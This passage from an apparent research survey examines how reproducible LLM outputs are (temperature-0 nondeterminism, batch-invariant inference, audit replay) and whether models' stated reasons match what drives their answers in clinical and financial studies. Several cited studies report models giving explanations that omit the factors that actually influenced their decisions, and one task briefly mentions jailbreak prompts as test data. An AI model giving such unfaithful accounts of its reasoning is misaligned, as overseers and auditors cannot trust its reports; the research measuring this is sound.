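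Stability depended on the access route for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Through the Claude API, it changed its label on 4 prompts, its passages on 11 and its full output on 31. Through Amazon Bedrock, the same version with the same settings changed them on 0, 1 and 2 prompts. The difference in labels could be chance (p = 0.125), but the differences in passages and full output are too large to be chance. Suzuki found no clear difference between routes for the other six models.

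Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt on each day, so testing on a single day would have shown no instability. Between the two days, however, its label changed on one prompt through one Google route and on two prompts through the other.

An API can start serving a different model under the same name during a study. Suzuki had planned to report on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by 13 October the Gemini API was answering requests for it with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google had recorded the switch in its release notes five days earlier, but someone who checked only the model name in their own code would have missed it.

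### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee repetition

Many providers no longer offer a temperature of 0, the setting at which the decoder should always pick the top-scoring token. Eight of Suzuki's deployments, including those of Opus 5.5 and both GPT-6 models, rejected temperature 0 and ran with their default sampling. The four Google deployments accepted the value but ignored it. Google's documentation confirms this for Gemini 3.6 Flash and says future models will return an error instead. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, reports that DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model also says the setting has no effect. In the study, that model received the same prompt twice at temperature 0 and gave the same correct answer with two different derivations.

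Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 in Suzuki's commercial tests, so much of the variation in the table probably comes from random sampling, which the customer could not turn off. Suzuki measured the deployments from outside, as a customer would, and does not assign causes.

Haiku 4.5 still changed its label on four prompts through the Claude API. Rounding is one possible cause. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

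A language model performs a vast number of such additions for every token. The resulting errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, give an example in which two answers to the same question diverged. In one, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the rest of each answer followed from a different word. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, with the models always selecting the top token. On one set of competition problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. This variation disappeared when they repeated the test with 32-bit numbers, which keep more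 digits than the usual 16-bit ones.

The order of additions can change on a single server because the server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for large and small batches. The order for one customer's request therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects another common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. It rejects this for the normal operation of a language model because the same set of requests, processed together, gives the same result every time.

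Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Besides batching, outputs can vary because servers save calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way, which changes how many tokens they process in one step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that the batch can't vary. In Suzuki's data for Gemini 3.6 Flash through the Gemini API, two runs on the same day gave different outputs in 0.2% of pairs when neither had used saved calculations, and in 99.8% of pairs when exactly one had. The label never changed in these pairs.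 The OpenAI deployments showed no such pattern, so their variation must have come from something else.

A fixed seed doesn't solve the problem either. The seed initializes the pseudo-random generator, so the same seed produces the same sequence of draws. But if rounding slightly shifts the probabilities, a draw near the boundary between two tokens can select a different token. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues (2026) found that hosted models at temperature 0 with fixed seeds reproduced their own output only 22% of the time, compared with 96% for models on local machines. They also found that the hosted outputs remained very similar in meaning by an automatic score, although such a score can be high even when two outputs reach opposite conclusions.

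### Batch-invariant inference

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making each kernel add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which is called batch-invariant inference. With this method, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts were identical.

Suzuki tested the method on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. Eight concurrent senders together submitted each of the 70 prompts five times to one server at temperature 0. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs were identical to those from an earlier test that had sent the requests one by one. With it off, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, the cited passages on 8 and the label on 5. This comparison is the study's cleanest evidence on causes because only one setting changed. It shows that rounding differences can reverse an assessment or change its evidence even without random sampling.

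The method is somewhat slower. Suzuki's 350 calls took 65.9 minutes with it and 55.9 without it, an increase of 18%. In an early test by Thinking Machines Lab with another model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42, but the lab's engineers had not yet put much work into speed.

Batch invariance also doesn't remove all variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that models produced when a server processed the same text in different ways. With the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, the software Suzuki used, the scores matched every time on one Llama model, but a small Gemma model produced mismatches in every type of test. Most differences in raw scores are too small to change a token. But after reading this work, Suzuki lowered the number of prompt tokens the server could process in one step and sent eight requests at once. The output changed for more than 110 of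 776 assessments in each of two runs, and the label changed for six in one run and eight in the other. Qin and colleagues built an inference engine with a machine-checked proof that such scheduling choices can't affect the result, under stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler.

### What replay gives an auditor

Suzuki proposes that language models used in regulated work should have to give exactly the same output for the same request, and built a pipeline to meet this condition. The pipeline extracts text from the documents, finds the relevant passages, has Gemma 4 write the assessment, and checks its quotations against the source. For 776 pairs of device and requirement, the output of every stage was identical, byte for byte, after restarts, interruptions and changes of order, on a second machine with the same type of GPU, and on a later day. Suzuki's company sells the pipeline,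 Suzuki has applied for a patent on it, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the result, but an earlier experiment by Thinking Machines Lab supports the central claim about batching.

The main benefit is that an auditor can rerun an old assessment and confirm that the recorded system produces it. This could also help someone investigate a single disputed decision. A stored copy of the output preserves what the expert saw but can't show that the system still behaves the same way.

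Exact repetition also makes changes traceable. Suppose a company updates one document and a label switches from Satisfied to Not satisfied. If labels also switch by chance, the company needs many runs to find out whether the update caused the switch. In a deterministic pipeline, one run before and one after are enough. Suzuki demonstrated this by moving the pipeline to a different type of GPU, which changed 34 of the 776 labels, and using the stored records to trace each difference to the stage where it began.

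Customers of hosted models mostly can't get these benefits, because they control neither the hardware nor the batching. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a small test in which a hosted model reproduced none of four responses to identical requests with the same seed, while a server the researchers controlled reproduced all 34. Providers also retire hosted models on a few months' notice, while European rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants. A company that wants to replay its assessments has to run the model itself and archive the software. Once the GPUs are no longer available, it will have only the stored outputs.

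Suzuki states that reproducible outputs can be inaccurate and that reproducibility alone is not enough to validate a system. The study did not measure how often the labels were correct or whether an expert would have picked the same evidence.

Determinism also hides the uncertainty in a judgment without removing it. For the requirement about ten measurements, Opus 5.5 answered "Cannot determine" three times, "Satisfied" once and "Not satisfied" once. If a deterministic server had returned the "Satisfied" run, an auditor could have replayed it a thousand times and found the same confident reason and genuine quotation. This is a practical concern, because changing the GPU changed 30 labels among the 650 assessments whose prompts stayed identical, and all 30 had been perfectly repeatable on the original machine.

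Replay also doesn't show what a reworded request would return, which is why Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, measured repeated and reworded questions separately. A fixed seed can make this limitation harder to notice, because every rerun of the same prompt matches and the test-retest reliability looks perfect. But a new wording changes the probabilities and in effect makes a new draw. In the earlier hypothetical example with several wordings, a single run would therefore still have a reliability of only 0.50 for predicting what other wordings would produce.

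Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go further and argue against exact repetition as a default goal. They prefer a stable distribution of outputs, because tests based on one fixed output miss rare failures and failures on paraphrased prompts. Suzuki answers that evaluators can still estimate uncertainty with a deterministic pipeline by deliberately varying its configuration, as the change of GPU did. Changing the GPU is a weak test, since small rounding differences mainly affect nearly tied choices.

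An assessment can be sampled repeatedly and still be exactly reproducible. Qin and colleagues use a definition of determinism that requires identical results only when requests have the same prompt and the same random seed. A company could therefore run each assessment with 20 different seeds and record every seed. An auditor could then see how often each label and each piece of evidence came up, and replay any run exactly.

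## Clinical concepts cited across ten runs

Suzuki's character-by-character comparison could not distinguish a new reason from a change in punctuation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi made reasons easier to compare by having models list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They used 150 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where each question describes a patient and offers five answers. Six models answered every question in ten independent runs at a temperature of 0.7. In each run, the model wrote out its reasoning, listed three to five clinical concepts it relied on (its "key factors"), picked an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

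### Similar texts, different lists

The researchers compared the runs in three ways. They measured text similarity by converting each run's reasoning into an embedding and calculating the cosine similarity for all 45 pairs of runs. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. They measured answer consistency as the share of runs that gave the same answer, so seven matching answers out of ten count as 0.7. They compared the lists of key factors by averaging their Jaccard overlap over all pairs of runs.

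| Model | Text similarity | Answer consistency | Overlap of cited concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

GPT-4o-mini looks very stable on the first two measures and very unstable on the third. Two lists of five concepts that share one have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, so a score of 0.13 means two runs typically shared about one concept. DeepSeek had by far the lowest text similarity but nearly the same overlap as GPT-4o-mini.

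The text similarity of 0.89 probably overstates how stable the reasons were, because accounts of the same patient have similar embeddings whatever reasons they give. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 answer the same 44 questions about a research paper eight times. The answers had an average similarity of 0.66, not much higher than the average of 0.59 between four different models answering the same questions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result for research hypotheses that models wrote in response to the same paper, with a similarity of 0.72 within one model and 0.64 between models from different providers. Most of the similarity in both studies seems to come from the shared task.

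Bolla and colleagues give no baseline for the 0.89 similarity. If one model's texts about different patients had a similarity of 0.40, 0.89 would be 82% of the way from that baseline to identical. If they had a similarity of 0.75, it would be only 56% of the way. The baseline also depends on the embedding model. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) notes that some produce similarities that average around 0.5 and others close to 0.

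*Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) used the same kind of comparison with people. Participants took a reasoning test twice, and a person's two sets of answers were closer to each other than to other people's answers. This is evidence of a stable personal pattern that a high similarity score alone could not provide.

Dalla Pria and colleagues measured the similarity of repeated answers by comparing embeddings of single responses, but for reworded prompts they compared embeddings averaged over 30 responses each. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between runs, so the similarity score for reworded prompts can be higher than the score for repeated answers even if rewording adds variation of its own.

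GPT-4o-mini's overlap of 0.13 may make its reasons look less stable than they were. The models named concepts in their own words, and the paper describes no step for matching synonyms. Suppose one run lists cleft palate, small jaw, heart defect, lithium exposure and DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder). Another lists palatal defect, micrognathia, cardiac anomaly, maternal lithium use and DiGeorge syndrome. A doctor would see the same five concepts in both, but exact matching would find only one in common, for an overlap of 0.11. A score as low as 0.13 could therefore come from lists that agree almost completely or from lists that hardly agree. Having models choose from a fixed list would avoid this problem but prevent them from citing other concepts.

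The same weakness affects a comparison between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, and Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can agree on an answer without sharing the reasons. But two runs of the same model shared only about 7% of their concepts on average (see the table above). MiniMax and MedGemma shared 9.3% with each other, which is more than either model shared between its own runs. On this measure, two models differ no more than two runs of one model do, and differences in wording could account for both results.

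### Removing a concept from the question

The fourth measure tests whether the cited concepts affected the answer. A model answers the full question and cites five concepts. The researchers then delete mentions of one concept from the question, ask again and check whether the answer changes. They repeat this for each concept, and the score is the share of the five whose removal changed the answer.

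In the paper's example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed vessel at the heart, and her mother took lithium during the pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini expected a low level of parathyroid hormone, which is typical of DiGeorge syndrome. It gave the same answer when the researchers deleted the mentions of the jaw and palate, so they counted "congenital dysmorphic features" as cited but unused. The answer changed when they deleted the mention of the malformed vessel, so they counted "cardiac anomalies" as causal. Three of the five concepts counted as causal, for a score of 0.60.

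Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts passed. The score was lower for correct answers (0.21) than for wrong ones (0.40). It was also lower where a model answered more consistently (Spearman rank correlation of −0.466 across the 900 combinations of model and question). Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model that always gives the same answer may be using a stable shortcut and adding plausible reasons afterwards.

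Chance could produce the same correlation. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Two runs of the untouched question then give different answers 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, so removing a concept that has no effect will still appear to change the answer in 42% of cases. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, that figure drops to 9.5%, and for a model that always gives the same answer it is zero. The score would therefore fall as consistency rises even if none of the cited concepts mattered.

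Scores for single questions are especially unreliable because the researchers compare all five removals with the same first answer. If the first run produces the rarer answer, each irrelevant concept has a 70% chance of looking causal. In this example, the model would score 0.60 or more on 37% of attempts with five irrelevant concepts.

The case of the newborn may contain chance changes of this kind. Two of the three concepts that passed, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, don't appear in the case as the paper prints it. The model inferred them, although one answer option, low parathyroid hormone, means almost the same as hypoparathyroidism. If there was nothing to delete, the model received the same question again. This is also the question on which GPT-4o-mini changed its diagnosis after one of three rewordings, so its answer was not firm.

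### The missing control

Researchers can measure how often answers change by chance by asking the unchanged question again. The paper describes no such control for the removal test, but its other results allow a rough check. If a model's consistency is 0.92, 8% of its runs depart from the most common answer. Two runs differ at most 16% of the time, because at least one of them must depart from that answer. They differ at least 8% of the time, because whatever the first run answers, the second gives the same answer at most 92% of the time.

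As a second comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times and recorded how often each model kept its original answer.

| Model | Two untouched runs differ (calculated range) | Answer changed after rewording | Answer changed after removing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8–16% | 16% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9–18% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4–8% | 10% | 23% |
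| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17–34% | 30% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27–54% | 51% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 8–16% | 14% | 33% |

For MiniMax, GLM and OpenBioLLM, removing a cited concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did, and chance could explain the changes. For the other three models, removing a cited concept changed the answer 9 to 19 percentage points more often than rewording did, so at least some of the concepts they cited probably affected their answers.

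The calculated ranges assume that the removal test also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which the paper doesn't state. OpenBioLLM's 28% is close to the lowest rate that chance could produce at that setting, so the temperature may have been lower. A lower temperature would make chance changes rarer, but the correlation with consistency would still be hard to interpret. When an answer varies between runs at 0.7, two options are often about equally likely, and almost any edit can then change the answer, even one that removes nothing relevant.

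*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 919 MedQA questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers when the gender was swapped, and 14.1% when a sentence was reworded instead, changing about as many tokens. The first figure alone would look like gender bias. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

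In a second experiment, on questions about what care a patient needs, Yang and colleagues also compared edits with repeated runs of the unedited prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of these did not clearly exceed the effect of rewording. A removal test therefore needs to control for both sampling noise and rewording, although part of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from differences between the two statistical tests. The rewording should also change about as much text as the edit does. On one task, changing 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, while changing 60% altered 14%. The rewordings in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* rephrase whole questions, so they may be too strict a control for deleting a few words.

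Redundant evidence biases the removal score in the other direction. If the cleft palate and the malformed vessel each point to DiGeorge syndrome, a model may use both and still keep its answer when either one is removed, so the test would count both as unused. Easy questions probably contain more of these overlapping clues, which could help explain why correct answers had lower scores. The 23.3% could be too high because of chance changes or too low because of redundancy, and it isn't possible to tell from the paper's data which bias is larger.

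Better evidence supports the general warning that consistent answers can mislead. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong answer under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 MedQA questions.

Some figures in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* also differ between tables. DeepSeek's text similarity is 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another, and GPT-4o-mini's removal score appears as both 0.25 and 0.23. MiniMax's answer consistency is listed as the highest in one table, at 0.93, but another table has 0.91 for MiniMax and 0.96 for MedGemma. The six models' removal scores average 0.25, not 0.233. These discrepancies don't change the contrast between GPT-4o-mini's similar texts and dissimilar lists, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

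Most of the six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models may cite concepts more consistently. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), however, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in all five runs on only 30 to 75% of clinical questions, depending on the benchmark and set-up. A removal test on a stronger model would need the same controls.

### Comparing distributions of answers

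Counting changed answers can miss a real effect, even with a control. Suppose removing a concept raises the probability of the leading answer from 0.7 to 0.9. Runs of the original and edited questions would then differ 34% of the time, less than the 42% for two runs of the original, so the count would show no effect even though the concept mattered. Researchers can avoid this by running both versions many times and comparing how often each answer comes up.

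In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses to each version of a question. They measured how far the distribution of answers moved when they removed a concept from the question, and how often the explanations cited that concept as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures. On 30 MedQA questions, it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For one patient, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, although that concept had the largest effect on the answer.

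This method needs many runs. In the example above, the shift of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of about 17 points with ten runs of each version and about 8 points with 50. Matton and colleagues also pooled information across related concepts to reduce noise, but their estimates are still imprecise, with an interval for Claude of 0.01 to 0.59.

Researchers can apply a similar control to the text of the reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a forecasting model news articles and removed them one at a time. They ran each original prompt three times and used the similarity among those traces as a baseline. The stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 removals, and in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it did between runs of the original prompt. The articles appear to have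 influenced these forecasts without visibly changing the reasoning. Some of the shifts may still be noise, since each probability was an average of only three runs. If single forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, two such averages will differ by more than 5 points about half the time by chance alone.

Unstable lists of concepts become a practical problem when a system acts on them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deletes every concept a model's explanation doesn't cite and asks the question again, so that those concepts can't influence the final answer. In one test, this raised the correlation between influence and citation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. But the method guarantees a complete explanation only if the model cites the same concepts both times. If its list changes,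 the second answer can depend on a concept that the second explanation leaves out.

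## Top three reasons for financial and risk decisions

The clinical concept lists looked unstable partly because models could name the same concept in different words. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY avoided this problem by having models choose their reasons from a fixed list. They then changed the inputs to test whether the stated reasons had affected the decisions.

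In the first of two tasks, a model matches a client to one of 13 financial advisors. The researchers created 100 synthetic client profiles, each with 18 features such as age, annual income and financial goals. In the second task, the model rates a prompt's risk from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each of the 100 prompts combines an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, including profanity, personal information and jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safeguards).

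With each decision, the model names the three features that most influenced that decision, in order of importance. The instructions tell the model to consider whether changing a feature would change the outcome, and whether the feature alone would determine the outcome. The study covers eight settings: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort from none to high. All requests use a temperature of 0.

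### What an instability of 0.235 means

Before the main test, the researchers compared ways of asking for reasons. They measured positional instability, the share of the three positions whose feature changes when the model receives the same input again. With two prompts that differed only in whether the model had to use the list, they found:

| Task | Free choice of words | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
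| Matching clients to advisors | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Rating prompts for risk | 0.858 | 0.240 |

Multiplied by three, 0.929 means that about 2.8 of the three positions changed on a repeat query, and 0.235 means that about 0.7 did. But the measure counts a change of order as a change of reason. Suppose the first response names financial goals, age and investible assets:

| Second response | Positional instability | Reasons in common |
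|---|---|---|
| Financial goals, investible assets, age | 0.67 | 3 |
| Financial goals, age, occupation | 0.33 | 2 |
| Occupation, financial goals, age | 1.00 | 2 |

An instability of 0.235 could mean that two reasons swapped places in 35% of repeat queries and the three reasons themselves never changed, or that a new reason replaced one of the three in about 70% of repeat queries. An auditor would care which of these happened but couldn't tell from the average.

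The two fixed-list figures also have different baselines. In the financial task, three features drawn at random from 18 would have an instability of 0.944, because each position would match one time in 18. In the risk task, a model that cites only features in the prompt has three or four to choose from, so random choice would give 0.67 or 0.75. The financial figure of 0.235 is about a quarter of its random baseline. The risk figure of 0.240 is about a third of its own, if the comparison used prompts like those in the main test.

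Some of the stability may also come from stock answers, as when a model cites damage to explain nearly every refund. Financial goals, age and investible assets were among the most cited features, but the paper doesn't compare the lists models gave for different clients.

Reasons chosen from a list can still change with the wording of the prompt. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three models decide whether two database records described the same thing and score how much each field had contributed. They also used fixed fields and a temperature of 0. The correlation between field rankings from different prompt styles was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

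### Removed paraphrase or a limit on what the model can say

Part of the drop from 0.929 to 0.235 comes from no longer counting paraphrases as changes. The rest would come from the list restricting what the model can output.

Researchers could separate the two by having a judge assign each free answer to one of the 18 features and then recalculating the instability. Paraphrase would account for about nine tenths of the drop if the result were 0.30, and slightly less than half if it were 0.60. Pawar and colleagues don't report this figure, so the split is unknown, although paraphrase probably accounts for a large part of the drop.

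The advisor list contains only features of the client, so a model that favored whichever advisor came first in the prompt could not give that as a reason. It would have to name three client features instead, and it might name the same three every time.

The requested format can also influence an answer that isn't a list. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) asked models to pick any word. The most popular word made up 41% of ordinary replies and 64% of replies in JSON, a standard data format. Across all the questions, each model's answers varied almost as much from run to run in JSON as in ordinary replies, so the format mainly changed which answers the models gave.

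A fixed list doesn't guarantee stable choices either. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), six models repeatedly chose the five attributes of a survey respondent that would best predict an answer. The most stable model, Llama 3.3 70B, put the same attribute first in only 58% of runs.

More structure can make explanations worse while making them look better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own classification of it. When the models first had to identify the key evidence, their edits overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but reversed the classification less often. It is unclear whether the fixed list had a similar effect at BNY, because the researchers there measured the influence of reasons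 only for the fixed-list prompt.

### Necessity and sufficiency

To test the stated reasons, Pawar and colleagues gave each feature two scores. The necessity score measures how often the decision changes when only that feature changes. The sufficiency score measures how often the decision stays the same when the model knows only that feature:

necessity = trials with a different decision / valid trials

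sufficiency = trials with the original decision / valid trials

Each score uses three trials. In the advisor task, the researchers test necessity by replacing the client's value for a feature with a very different one, such as the opposite end of the income scale. They test sufficiency by replacing the other 17 features with "[UNKNOWN]". In the risk task, they test necessity by deleting the passage in question and sufficiency by deleting all the other risky passages. Even a one-point change in the risk score counts.

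In an invented example, a model recommends advisor A to a 62-year-old founder who owns a business:

| Feature | Advisor after changing it | Necessity | Advisor when only it is known | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business ownership | A, A, B | 0.33 | A, A, A | 1.00 |
| Age | C, C, C | 1.00 | B, D, B | 0.00 |

Business ownership alone leads the model to choose advisor A, but changing it has little effect because the client's occupation still favors A. Changing the client's age can reverse the choice, even though age alone doesn't lead the model to choose A. Either business ownership or age could therefore reasonably be called the most important feature.

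The researchers compared the order of the three stated reasons with the order of their scores. The average rank correlations across the eight settings were:

| Task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Matching clients to advisors | 0.349 | 0.354 |
| Rating prompts for risk | 0.431 | 0.580 |

With three items and no ties, the correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 when two adjacent items are swapped, so these results are modest. They varied widely across settings, from 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 (necessity, risk task) to 0.755 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (sufficiency, risk task).

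The correlations are low partly for technical reasons. If only one feature matters and the model correctly puts it first, the other two features' scores tie at zero and the correlation is 0.87 instead of 1. Noise from using three trials lowers it further. The average is also biased upward because it leaves out responses where all three scores are equal. For example, a model that always picked the first advisor would have a necessity score of zero for every feature, so its responses would be left out of the necessity average.

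The order of the reasons is somewhat informative. In the advisor task, changing the first reason changed the recommendation in 73% of trials, compared with 58% for the second and 48% for the third. Stated reasons were much more accurate in aggregate. Across the 18 client features, the correlation between how often models cited a feature and its average necessity was 0.903. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about what generally drives the recommendations from many explanations, even if the explanation for one client is unreliable. In the risk task, the correlation was 0.690, and models cited jailbreak attempts most often although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence.

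### Stronger reasons left out

In 57.6% of advisor responses, at least one feature that the model didn't cite had a higher necessity score than the weakest of the three it did cite. For sufficiency, the figure was 58.1%. The rates were lower in the risk task, at 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency, but when a prompt has only three risky passages and the model cites all three, there is no uncited passage that could score higher.

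The 57.6% is easy to misread because it compares the most influential of 15 uncited features with the least influential of three cited ones. If no feature mattered and every trial had an independent 10% chance of a different recommendation, some uncited feature would still appear more influential than the weakest cited one in about 98% of responses.

In a smaller test, the researchers had GPT-5.4 without reasoning rank all 18 features for 40 clients. The fourth feature had a higher necessity score than the third in only 7.7% of responses, but in 55.0% at least one feature ranked below third scored higher than the lowest-scoring of the top three. So the model ranked features fairly well around the cutoff, and much of the 57.6% probably comes from having so many features to compare.

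*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) offers stronger evidence that stated reasons can miss the main influence on a choice. The language models chose between two options with four attributes each and named the most important attribute. For each model setting and subject, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 4,800 earlier choices to infer which attribute had driven each new choice. The named attribute matched the inferred one 61.0% of the time. Many mismatches occurred when the top two attributes were nearly tied. The mismatch rate was 42.0% in those cases and 11.0% in cases with a clear leader. In 314 cases where the stated and inferred attributes differed, removing the inferred one changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one.

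Freedman and Toni also asked the model, in a fresh conversation, to score all four attributes. The top attribute was then more repeatable across runs and prompt layouts, with an agreement of 0.687 instead of 0.624. But it did not match the inferred driver more often, with match rates of 0.564 and 0.572.

### More reasoning

GPT-5.4 left out fewer features with a higher sufficiency score as its reasoning effort increased, but the order of its reasons didn't improve steadily.

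| Reasoning effort | Stronger feature left out, advisors | Stronger feature left out, risk | Correlation with necessity, advisors | Correlation with sufficiency, advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

The fall from 76% to 40% suggests that reasoning helps the model select its reasons, but ties could also explain it, because the comparison doesn't count them. If a model that reasons more is less likely to reach its original decision from a single known feature, more scores will tie at zero and fewer omissions will appear. The average sufficiency scores at each level of effort would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

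### Three trials and one feature at a time

With three trials, a score can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and one decision that changes by chance moves the score by a third. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It counts an edit as effective if it changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is 15 points or less. The BNY scores also need a control for chance changes, which *Instability Floors* (2026) applies to medical agents but the clinical removal test lacked.

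Pawar and colleagues ran one check that partly serves this purpose. In trials with Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, they replaced risky passages with others from the same category. The risk score changed in about 31% of trials, whether the passage belonged to the first, second or third stated reason. In the main test, deleting the passage behind the third reason changed the score in only 22% of trials. The comparison is rough because the main test covers more models and a new passage may be more or less serious than the old one. Still, it gives little reason to think that the third stated reason usually mattered.

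As in the clinical test, changing one feature at a time also misses overlapping evidence, because income, net worth and investible assets all describe a client's wealth. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object to such tests in general because the tests treat each part of the input as contributing independently. Changing related features together would help.

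Another problem with the sufficiency score is that a client with 17 unknown features is unlike anyone the system would normally advise. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) prove in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on what replaces the missing information. Replacing the unknown features with values from other plausible clients might therefore give different scores.

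All the clients and prompts are synthetic, and BNY can't release them because they draw on proprietary material and include potentially harmful content. Results on real financial records also show partial agreement, though for small, older models. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four models whether each feature would raise, lower or not affect their predictions of events such as bankruptcy. The best model's answers matched the measured effects 57.2% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

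In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) show a controlled way to measure how much a feature influences advice for real clients. They gave seven models the profiles of 800 US households and changed only the stated willingness to take risks, using answers the same person had given two years apart. When the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The study didn't ask the models for reasons, but a bank could do so and check whether the explanations mention willingness to take risks mainly for the clients whose advice depends most on it.

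## Reports of strain that follow the wording of a tool

The models in the clinical and financial studies gave reasons for their decisions, so researchers could test those reasons by changing the input. A model's report of strain can't be checked this directly, so in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien tested whether a model's rating of its own strain changes when the surrounding wording changes but the task doesn't.

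### An impossible task and a tool that does nothing

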